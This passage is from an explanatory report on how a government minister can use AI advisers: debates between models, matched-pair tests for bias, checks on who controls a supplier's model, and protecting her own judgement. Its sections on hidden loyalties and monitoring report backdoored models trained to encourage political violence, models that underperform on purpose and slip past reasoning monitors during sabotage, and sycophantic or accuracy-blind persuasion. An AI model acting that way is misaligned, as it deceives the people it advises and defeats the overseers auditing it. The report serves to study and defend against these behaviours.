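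Schneider and Schramm also gave each model different information, which had little effect. However, the extra information did not improve forecasts even before the discussion, so the models had little worth sharing. Both results fit the idea that discussion helps when participants can tell one another something new. A ministry could therefore let each debater search for its own evidence before a debate, although it should give advisers identical files when it wants separate second opinions.

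### How much a verdict is worth

Suppose one of the 31 infected farm workers may have caught the virus from a housemate instead of a bird. If he did, the virus has already passed between people at least once. The minister's staff put the chance at 20 per cent, and an independent panel watches a debate about it. If such panels reach the right verdict 70 per cent of the time, for true and false claims alike, then

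P(true | panel accepts the claim) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.38 = 37 per cent

Even if the panel accepts the claim, it is still more likely to be false than true, so an official who told the minister that "the panel found human-to-human spread" would badly mislead her. If the panel rejects the claim, the probability that it is true falls to 0.06 / 0.62, or about 10 per cent.

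Staff need to know how often a panel accepts true claims and how often it accepts false ones, because an overall accuracy of 70 per cent can hide a tendency to accept claims. Suppose a panel accepts 90 per cent of true claims but also 50 per cent of false ones, which averages 70 per cent accuracy when half the claims are true. If a claim had a 20 per cent chance of being true before the debate, the panel's acceptance would raise that chance only to 31 per cent, while its rejection would cut it to 5 per cent.

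A judge's verdict reflects what she believed before the debate, so it is easy to count the same opinion twice. Suppose the minister judges the debate herself, starting out 20 per cent confident in the claim and ending at 37. The debate multiplied her odds by 2.3, and the 37 already includes both that change and her initial doubts. If she treats the 37 as fresh evidence and combines it with her original 20, she multiplies odds of 1 to 4 by odds of 7 to 12 and gets 13 per cent. She would then believe the claim less than before, even though the debate supported it.

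The same mistake is possible with a panel whose members have read the same briefings as the minister. Judges in the COVID-19 experiment were usually right even before the debate, so their final accuracy mostly reflects what they knew at the start. How a judge's answer changed is more informative. Among judges with mainstream views, the results imply that 43.3 per cent of those who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and 13.4 per cent of those who began with the right answer switched to the wrong one. If those rates applied here, a judge who began by rejecting the claim and then accepted it would multiply the odds by

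43.3 / 13.4 = 3.2

and raise the 20 per cent to about 45. A judge who accepted the claim both before and after would multiply them by only

(100 − 13.4) / (100 − 43.3) = 1.5

and raise it to about 28. The two judges cast the same final vote.

Staff should also avoid multiplying the odds by 2.3 for every judge who accepts the claim, because judges who have read the same debate are not independent. If five independent judges all accepted the claim, its probability would rise from 20 to 95 per cent.

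### Setting up the vaccine debate

The ministry should debate factual claims that could change the decision, such as the claim about the housemate or a claim that an order placed in six months would arrive after the next influenza season. It should not debate the recommendation itself, "The government should buy the vaccine," because a judge could accept it for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

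The ministry needs two debater models of similar strength, preferably from different suppliers, and should assign their sides by lot. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI debaters persuade people or models more readily when they argue for what they already believe. If each debater defends its own view, a judge cannot tell whether a case is persuasive because it is strong or because the debater believes it. The ministry should therefore run the debate twice, with the sides swapped and different judges each time. If both panels favour the same answer, that is evidence for the answer, but if both favour the same debater, the result mainly shows which debater argues better.

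Earlier work suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second, so Carro and colleagues had both debaters submit each round's argument at the same time. They also limited each turn to 100 words, and the ministry could set the same limit.

Debaters should cite only documents that staff can open. Before the debate, each system puts its evidence in a shared archive, and a clerk confirms where the documents came from. Software then checks that every quotation matches its source. A debater can still quote a sentence out of context, but its opponent can respond by quoting the surrounding text.

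The judges should include people who understand influenza and people who do not, and nobody whose career depends on the purchase. They write down a probability before the debate and another after it, and vote without talking to one another, since discussion did not clearly help in the experiments. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) found that both sides tend to expect victory, so the debaters' confidence is no substitute for the judges' estimates. The paper's form for AI judges is worth borrowing. The judge lists each major point of disagreement, quotes both sides on it and assesses the evidence for each.

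The ministry also has to find out how accurate its panel is. It can stage practice debates on claims from past outbreaks, using claims whose answers it knows but the judges do not. A hundred 11-minute debates would take each judge about 18 hours. If the panel got 70 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 79 per cent. The ministry could then justify giving the housemate claim a probability between 28 and 48 per cent if the panel accepted it. This range assumes that the practice claims are as hard as the real one.

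### Multiple advocacy

Governments have tried to organise disagreement among human advisers in a similar way. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Alexander George (1972) proposed that presidents turn conflicts between their officials into a balanced debate. The president would make sure that someone argued for each serious option, compensate for differences in the advocates' resources, and watch for nine kinds of malfunction. The national security adviser would manage this process as its "custodian". George thought the custodian should not also advise on policy, speak for it in public, carry it out or protect the president's personal power.

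AI debaters solve some of the problems that human advocates face. A ministry can give two systems the same computing time, whereas departments differ in staff, allies and access to the president. An AI debater also has no career to protect. George cites an account in which Vice-President Hubert Humphrey argued against bombing North Vietnam in 1965 and was then shut out of the inner circle for months, until he decided to "get back on the team". Destler (1972), replying to George in *Comment*, quotes a Kennedy aide who said that a president who chooses between conflicting advice also chooses between advisers, and will be slow to overrule a cabinet officer whose prestige is at stake. A minister can overrule an AI debater without offending it, though doing so might offend the official who bought the system.

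Other weaknesses carry over to AI debate:

- The custodian may take sides. Alexander Moens, who studied foreign policy under President Jimmy Carter, argues that Carter's adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski changed from a broker into an advocate. In the vaccine debate, an official who wanted the purchase could choose claims that favoured it.
- The custodian may lack power. Destler objected that George had defined the role carefully but paid little attention to how anyone would get the leverage to perform it.
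- Advocates can offer straw men, options that exist only to make the preferred one look good. An AI adviser could do the same when it draws up a list.
- Crises leave little time for debate, although George thought they made it more important. AI systems can argue in minutes, but people still need time to check the sources.
- A lively debate can rest on poor information. In 1954 officials argued vigorously over whether the United States should intervene at Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had besieged the French. President Eisenhower decided against it, but George concluded that none of the participants had an adequate analysis behind his position.

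George acknowledged that this part of his theory drew on a narrow set of foreign policy decisions. Thirty years later, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002) concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied it too unevenly to evaluate it clearly.

### Finding the point in dispute

Debate may help a leader most by showing which facts a disagreement depends on. Suppose the two systems argue about the housemate and keep returning to whether he had entered a poultry shed in the week before he fell ill. Staff can settle that by checking the farm's shift records. If the records would show no shed work in 60 per cent of cases where a worker caught the virus from a person, but only 5 per cent where he caught it from a bird, then finding none multiplies the odds that he caught it from a person by 12. The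 probability rises from 20 to 75 per cent, compared with 37 after a panel's verdict. Even if the judges picked the wrong winner, the debate would still have shown staff which records to check.

Simply asking an adviser what its conclusion depends on works badly. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, define cruxes as sub-questions that a model answers differently from one attempt to the next and that might have changed its conclusion. For 59 college basketball games, they asked a model to predict the cruxes, then compared nine of its finished forecasts in pairs to find the actual ones. When they combined the two lists and grouped questions that meant the same thing, only 13.4 per cent of the groups contained questions from both lists. Shuffling the list labels at random would have produced 39.2 per cent. On 15 Metaculus questions, the overlap was 39.9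 per cent, against 70.9 per cent for random shuffling, although there the model predicting the cruxes did not have the search results behind the forecasts. Identifying cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better, but for the basketball games it still found only 28.6 per cent of them.

Reber and colleagues compared separate forecasts, not debates, and used mostly small models. But their result suggests that staff should look for the decisive questions in arguments the systems have actually made. Debate produces such arguments and gives each side a reason to attack the other's weakest premise. It will not expose a false premise that both systems accept. No one has yet tested whether people make better forecasts when they know a model's cruxes.

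## Testing for bias, hidden loyalty and outside control

Debate can expose a weak premise, but the minister also needs to know whether her adviser leans towards certain answers or serves someone else. Staff can ask it carefully varied questions, compare the answers, and find out who can change it. Specialists can also search the model for aims that its answers do not reveal.

### Four meanings of bias

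An adviser can be biased in at least four ways:

- It can make errors in one direction, like the three models that overestimated the chance of events on Metaculus by 7 to 14 percentage points.
- It can have a political slant, favouring the positions of one party or ideology.
- It can favour its owner, or the state where its owner is based.
- It can lean towards whatever the user already thinks, which is sycophancy.

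An adviser that overstates every army's strength by 20 per cent favours no country, and staff who notice the error can divide its figures by 1.2. They can't correct a sycophantic adviser this way, because it overstates strength to some users and understates it to others.

Staff can find errors that tend to go in the same direction by comparing forecasts with outcomes. To test for the other three, they can change which party or company a question involves, or who is asking it, and see whether the advice changes.

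### Matched-pair tests

In a matched-pair test, staff ask an AI the same question twice, changing one detail that should make no difference. Suppose the company that owns the minister's AI adviser also holds shares in a vaccine manufacturer, A, which competes with manufacturer B. Staff describe 400 vaccine offers, with prices, delivery dates and trial results. In separate sessions, they ask the adviser whether the ministry should accept each offer, once with A's name on it and once with B's.

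In 340 pairs the advice is the same for both names. In the other 60 it changes, and in 45 of those the adviser accepts the offer from A and rejects the identical offer from B. An adviser that ignored the names would still give some inconsistent answers, because language models vary from one attempt to the next, but those changes would be equally likely to favour A or B. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 would be

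2 × [C(60,45) + C(60,46) + … + C(60,60)] / 2⁶⁰ ≈ 0.00013

or about one in 7,400. Here C(60,45) is the number of ways to choose 45 pairs out of 60.

The adviser almost certainly favours A, but the effect is modest. It accepted 30 more offers from A than from B, which is 7.5 per cent of the 400. The bias probably matters most when two offers are close, which is when a minister is most likely to follow advice.

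Small tests can easily miss a bias of this size. If six of 40 pairs show a change and those changes split five to one, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 22 per cent of the time. Staff who test many companies will also get some results that look suspicious by luck, and they should repeat those tests with new questions.

Staff will sometimes find it hard to tell which details should make no difference to the answer. If they swap Canada for Russia in a question about troops gathering on a border, an unbiased adviser may well change its answer, because the two countries have different histories. Staff can state all the relevant facts in the question and have someone who knows the region judge whether the swap is fair. This is better than using invented countries, which would show nothing about bias towards real ones.

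Matched pairs can also reveal omissions. If the adviser mentions a contaminated batch when the offer comes from B but leaves it out when the same offer comes from A, staff who compare the answers will see an omission they couldn't have detected from either answer alone.

### Measurements of political slant

Developers now use matched pairs of prompts to test for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of a policy and the other for an essay against it. Another AI model judges whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

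Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97 per cent of pairs and xAI's Grok 4 on 96. Two Claude models scored 95 and 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models gives 98.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI, using its own test, found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models.

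Anthropic was testing its own product, with a Claude model as the judge. When GPT-5 judged a sample of the answers, it agreed with Claude about even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, whereas human judges in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time. The AI judges were more consistent, but they could still share a mistaken idea of balance. Anthropic has published the prompts and the instructions for judges, so a government can rerun the test with its own judges.

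Independent researchers instead usually measure which answers models choose on political questionnaires. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 answers from six models. On 500 survey questions that divide American voters, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70 to 77 per cent of the time. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that every model it tested scored as economically left-wing and socially libertarian on a common political quiz.

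These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because a system can argue both sides equally well and still pick left-wing answers when asked for its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed on 94 per cent of Anthropic's pairs, yet it scored about −1.1 on a quiz that runs from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right). Llama 4 Maverick was the least even-handed model in Anthropic's comparison, but its score of −0.42 was the closest to the centre among the models Törnberg and Schimmel tested. A minister who reads that a model is "unbiased" therefore needs to ask whether the test measured how evenly it argues both sides or which answers it picks itself.

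Törnberg and Schimmel then added a short phrase in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats fell to between 14 and 43 per cent, and all six models moved to the right of centre. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to between 85 and 93 per cent.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models assume by default that a left-leaning academic is asking. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time, even though the question gave no clue about the person. The researchers acknowledge that a chatbot's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that the models lean left, adjust to whoever asks and have little room to move further left. Either way, a single questionnaire does not show what a model will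 tell a particular minister.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) cites further studies in which a model's measured slant changed with the topic, the wording and the way news stories framed an issue. Staff should therefore test the adviser exactly as the minister uses it. They can send half the questions as if from the minister's office and half as if from the opposition's. If the adviser supports the vaccine purchase for one office and opposes it for the other on the same facts, it is tailoring its advice to what each office seems to want.

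### Advice in foreign-policy crises

The most relevant public test for heads of government comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios on topics including crisis escalation, military intervention and alliances. The models chose between possible responses, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reports 66,473 data points on escalation.

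CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, which covers eight models, reports that Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 tended to choose escalation, while Claude, GPT, Mistral's model and the larger Llama 3.1 70B tended to choose de-escalation. The two Llama models come from the same company, so knowing who made a model is not enough to predict how hawkish its advice will be.

CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* found that all eight models it tested recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. If Washington and Beijing both consulted one of these models in the same crisis, it might encourage Washington to escalate and Beijing to hold back. The paper concludes that using off-the-shelf models for national security decisions remains high-risk.

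The country differences are harder to interpret than the difference between manufacturers A and B. Britain and China have different alliances and armed forces, so identical advice might be wrong for one of them. A model may also be predicting what each government would do instead of judging what it should do. Staff could check this by asking the model both questions. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so a government would have to rerun the scenarios on the model it uses.

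### What these tests miss

An adviser with a bias that affects one question in a thousand would probably pass a test of 400 pairs. The chance that even one of the affected questions appears is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ = 33 per cent

and one changed answer would not stand out from random variation. If the bias appears only when a government is about to go to war or to regulate the adviser's owner, staff have to write questions about those decisions. The adviser may then recognise the questions as a test.

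People also disagree about what counts as fair treatment. Anthropic says there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". It wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but someone has to decide where consensus exists. Equal treatment would be reasonable if the minister asked whether vaccination should be compulsory. If she asked whether the vaccine contains a live virus, an adviser that gave both answers equal support would mislead her. Many political disputes combine both kinds of question, and a score for even-handedness cannot distinguish between them.

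Matched pairs also miss any bias that affects both versions equally. For example, an adviser that is biased toward governments buying more vaccine from any supplier will treat A and B alike.

### Who can change the adviser

Some of the best evidence about outside control comes from contracts and computer records. A minister can ask who trained the system, who writes its standing instructions, who can change the system or those instructions, and whether she is using the version that was tested.

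Most governments depend on foreign companies for AI models. Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup* that an act of the British parliament contains text written by a language model, and that officials used AI to analyse departments' funding bids in the 2025 spending review. These systems use models from the United States and China. When Dunn asked whether such models could reflect the politics of the people who control them, a person who had been closely involved in the government's use of AI took the concern seriously. Most of his sources are unnamed, and he does not show that a supplier has influenced a decision.

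Standing instructions, which developers call a system prompt, are text that the model receives before every conversation and that the user usually does not see. They can change its behaviour a great deal. In Anthropic's tests on long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60 per cent of the time without standing instructions and 94 per cent of the time in the company's own app, which includes them. Businesses that build products on Claude can write their own instructions, and Anthropic does not require them to follow its standards on political balance.

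The minister may buy her AI adviser from a contractor that built it on another company's model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to state falsehoods it judged fairly harmless. A contractor could exploit a tendency like this through standing instructions, without changing the model. The ministry should therefore have the right to read every standing instruction and to be told before anyone changes one.

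A test result also covers only the tested configuration. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same trained model with different safeguards, so they can respond differently to the same request. If the ministry runs the adviser on its own computers, staff can calculate a hash of each file, a short code that changes if even one character of the file changes. They should compare the hashes for the model, the standing instructions and the search software with those of the tested version.

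A ministry that reaches the adviser over the internet cannot do this, because the supplier holds the files. Staff can instead send the adviser the same few hundred questions every week and look for unusual changes in its answers. But a dishonest supplier could recognise those questions and have the old version answer them, so staff should reword some questions and send some from ordinary users' accounts.

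### Hidden loyalties

Checking contracts and files will not help if the developer built the bias into the model from the start. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines this danger, which it calls "secret loyalties". Like a spy in a ministry, a system with a hidden loyalty does its ordinary work well and acts for someone else when the opportunity comes.

Forethought thinks that the head of a leading AI company is the most likely person to create such a system, although a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also try. In 2025 it judged that secretly doing this in a prominent model would be very difficult, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might object. If AI systems could do that work, a chief executive could order obedient ones to build the loyalty into the next model without involving those people. That model would then build it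 into its successors, and a government could eventually buy one of them.

The report is mainly about coups, but it notes that systems with hidden loyalties could also give misleading advice to their beneficiary's opponents. They could do excellent work for the beneficiary and deliberately worse work for everyone else.

Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it. It also calls for security that holds even against a company's senior executives. But it warns that auditors might fail if they have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or if the company gives them too little access. It also recommends that governments buy critical systems from several suppliers, which would make it harder for one person to control all of them. That protection would weaken if one supplier trained its model on another's outputs, because experiments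 have shown that models can pass on traits through data that appears harmless.

The scenario depends on AI more capable than any that existed when Forethought wrote about it. There is no public evidence that anyone has built a hidden loyalty into a commercial adviser, but researchers have built simple ones to test whether auditors could find them.

### Searching for a planted loyalty

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an exercise in which one group trained a model with a hidden objective and other teams, given different amounts of access, tried to discover it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that methods that examined the model's internal activity could recover the objective, while questioning the model never succeeded under realistic conditions.

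Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty to a particular politician in small open models of three sizes. They trained the models to encourage political violence when a user already held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician. In other conversations the models behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

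They then audited the models from outside, without looking at their internal activity. The methods included asking the models directly and writing the first words of an incriminating answer for them to complete. The results depended on what the auditors knew:

| What the auditors knew | How often they found the loyalty |
|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
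| The situation that triggers the loyalty, but not whom it serves | 0% |
| Whom it serves, but not what triggers it | 0 to 17%, depending on the method and the model |

The zeros cover 3,150 answers from seven versions of the models. When it didn't know the politician's name, an automated auditor that held longer conversations did no better.

When the auditors knew both the politician and the trigger, loyal behaviour appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of the automated conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations before any loyalty training. To distinguish real loyalty from a general willingness to agree with extremists, the researchers swapped in four other politicians. In one such test, 18 per cent of answers favoured the politician the model was trained to favour, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for the others.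 This was in effect a matched-pair test, and it worked because the auditors already knew which name to try.

An auditor who does not know whom the AI might secretly favor can test many names, but this could take a very large number of conversations. Testing 200 possible beneficiaries with 50 possible triggers, at 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000. The ministry would do better to begin with the obvious candidates, such as the supplier's owner, its largest investors and its home government.

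Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed their harmful examples with ordinary conversations and had another AI model rate 100 random samples for how worrying they were. When one in eight training examples was harmful, five of the seven samples that got the worst rating were harmful. When one in 32 was harmful, one of the three samples that got the worst rating was harmful. These results are enough to start an investigation, though the numbers are very small.

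Real cases would probably be harder. Training examples that slightly favour one vaccine manufacturer are much less noticeable than examples that encourage terrorism. The harmful data may also be much scarcer. Lamerton and Roger cite work by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters. If those 250 were among 100 million documents, an auditor who read 100,000 at random would have only a 22 per cent chance of seeing any of them.

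### Reading internal activity and written reasoning

An auditor with full access can record the numbers a model computes while it answers. One method uses a second program to separate these numbers into thousands of patterns, some of which people can recognise as topics or ideas. This method helped to uncover the hidden objective in the 2025 exercise. If a pattern associated with the owner's company appeared whenever the adviser compared vaccine offers, staff would know to check those comparisons for bias.

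A simpler tool, called a probe, combines some of the numbers into a single score. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes to detect "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave in response to a hidden signal. No one yet knows whether probes would work on a model trained to evade them. Lamerton and Roger have not tried either method on their own models but encourage others to.

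Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitoring software can search it for signs of deception. This needs no special knowledge of the model's internal workings, but it relies on the model writing down the thoughts that matter. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it deliberately underperformed in tests without the monitors noticing and sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage.

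OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide. It found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside innocent-looking text, and in other tests Astra broke safety and security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the company takes the trend seriously and says auditors need methods beyond reading a model's written reasoning. Anthropic similarly reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

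The loss matters to the minister who thought there was a 5 per cent chance that her adviser would mislead her on a decision as large as the vaccine purchase. Suppose a misleading adviser would give itself away in its written reasoning half the time. If staff read the reasoning behind that decision and find nothing, her 5 per cent falls to

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) = 2.6 per cent

If such an adviser would reveal itself in its reasoning only one time in ten, the probability falls to 4.5 per cent, and she has learned almost nothing from reading the reasoning. An incriminating passage would be strong evidence in either case.

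Future models may be even harder to monitor. Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through some of the model's layers repeatedly so that it can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors copying and extending the design until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

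### Who could audit for a government

Few ministries employ people who can do this work, so they have to rely on someone else's audit. Each possible auditor depends on people who may have an interest in the result:

- The developer has the best access and the most to lose. Anthropic ran most of the tests of its September models itself.
- Outside evaluators, such as METR, are more independent, but they usually need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. A developer can decide what they see and whether to invite them again.
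- Embedded evaluators work inside the company and can see more of how it trains its models. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to accept them. They too depend on the company for access, and may become reluctant to criticise people they work with every day.
- State institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, depend on their government for money and often on developers for access. They can help a leader who suspects a supplier. They are less useful to a parliament that suspects the leader of having made the adviser serve him personally.
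- An auditor appointed under the White House accord would depend on both sides. Six technology companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and it covers internal controls and external auditors. It is voluntary, so companies can stop complying, and the president chooses who oversees it.

Forethought recommends that several independent groups test models and that both the executive and the legislature develop their own technical expertise. A minister can also make access a condition of purchase, with a contract that could require the supplier to let auditors of her choice inspect the model, the training data and the standing instructions, and to tell her before changing any of them. A large government might get those terms, but a small one may have to share an audit with its allies and trust that none of them has an arrangement with the supplier.

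## Protecting the leader's own judgement

Every check described so far depends on a person's judgement. The minister decides which claims her staff should check, whether a debate has settled a point, and whether an auditor's doubts matter. An AI adviser that can sway these decisions can defeat the checks without tampering with them.

If an AI adviser could make an equally convincing case for either answer, the fact that it convinced a leader would be no evidence that its answer was right. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophy paper, argues that AI that is extremely persuasive but not reliably truthful would undermine beliefs that people form through argument.

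### Persuasion without accuracy

AI systems can already out-argue skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was human or AI. The human persuaders included debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

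The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
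| AI systems | About 13 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

Persuasiveness depended more on the number of claims than on their accuracy. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent. When limited to human message lengths and typing speeds, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things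 up.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

A minister differs from these volunteers in ways that may protect her. The researchers told the AI systems to persuade, whereas an AI adviser answering a neutral question may not try to. She may also know more about the subject, though this seems to help only a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but this would not help a minister who has to sign an order this week.

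### What agreement does to confidence

An adviser can also do harm by strengthening a view the leader already holds. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants. Those who discussed a conflict of their own with a sycophantic AI were afterwards more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to make amends, than those who used a non-sycophantic AI.

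That experiment compared two kinds of AI, so it does not show what people would have thought without AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared people with and without AI, using 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, from investing money to supporting public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before choosing. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet on average it moved people away from that leaning, and it brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the paper, 82 per cent had predicted the opposite.

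The likely explanation is that the chatbot told people things they had not considered, and that this outweighed the flattery. A more sycophantic version influenced people less. The ordinary chatbot also made people more confident in their decisions, and more accurate on questions with right answers. A minister whose staff have already raised the main objections may learn less from an adviser than these participants did, so flattery could influence her more.

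Leaders may also prefer a less accurate adviser. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary GPT model with a version instructed to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the accuracy-first version was right 82 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 60 per cent. But among 200 people who discussed policy with different versions, those who got the accuracy-first one found it less respectful and less satisfying, and trusted it less, than those who got the ordinary one. It did not change more opinions, but it more often left people less confident. A leader who chooses an adviser by how much she likes talking to it could easily reject the more accurate one.

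### Automation bias

Some leaders will accept advice without needing to be persuaded. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, either by accepting it without checking or by missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Much of the early evidence came from aviation and monitoring tasks. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Staff may therefore check an AI adviser less if it has an excellent record.

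The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work. Checking a superhuman adviser would nearly always take extra work.

Evidence from national security is limited but somewhat reassuring. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answers. The paper compares them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public who did the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI system's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, and the public in 9.0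 per cent. Counting only trials in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it includes everyone who received correct advice and did not switch. Judging by the number of trials, many of them had already given the right answer.

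The cadets were students rather than serving officials, and they could check the advice by looking at the aircraft's wings and tail. People may be more careful in their own jobs than in an online experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did realistic versions of their own work. Many of the studies that found a strong bias used online workers with no stake in the result.

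### Routines for receiving advice

Warning a leader about these dangers may help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand told some of 3,208 Americans that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning roughly halved how much a chatbot's arguments changed their opinions. The paper has not been peer reviewed. But in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), detailed warnings changed how people saw a flattering AI without making them less susceptible to its advice. People may guard more readily against an AI that argues with them than against one that agrees, so a leader needs routines that work even when she feels no need for them.

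A leader should write down her own view, with a probability, before she hears the AI's advice. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of consumer reviews influenced people most when they saw the summaries before the reviews, and often changed nothing once people had read the reviews. This supports forming a view from other sources first, but buying a product is very different from making policy. Writing down a view will not necessarily protect it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people recorded their answers and confidence in advance, but an AI that was always wrong still persuaded them 48 per cent of the time when they got no feedback.

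The written figure shows the minister how far her estimate has moved. Suppose she put the chance of sustained human spread at 4 per cent before reading the advice and 20 per cent afterwards. Her odds have gone from 1:24 to 1:4, a sixfold increase. She can then ask her staff which facts they have confirmed, and whether those facts together are six times as likely if sustained spread is coming as if it is not. If they are not, something other than the evidence has influenced her estimate.

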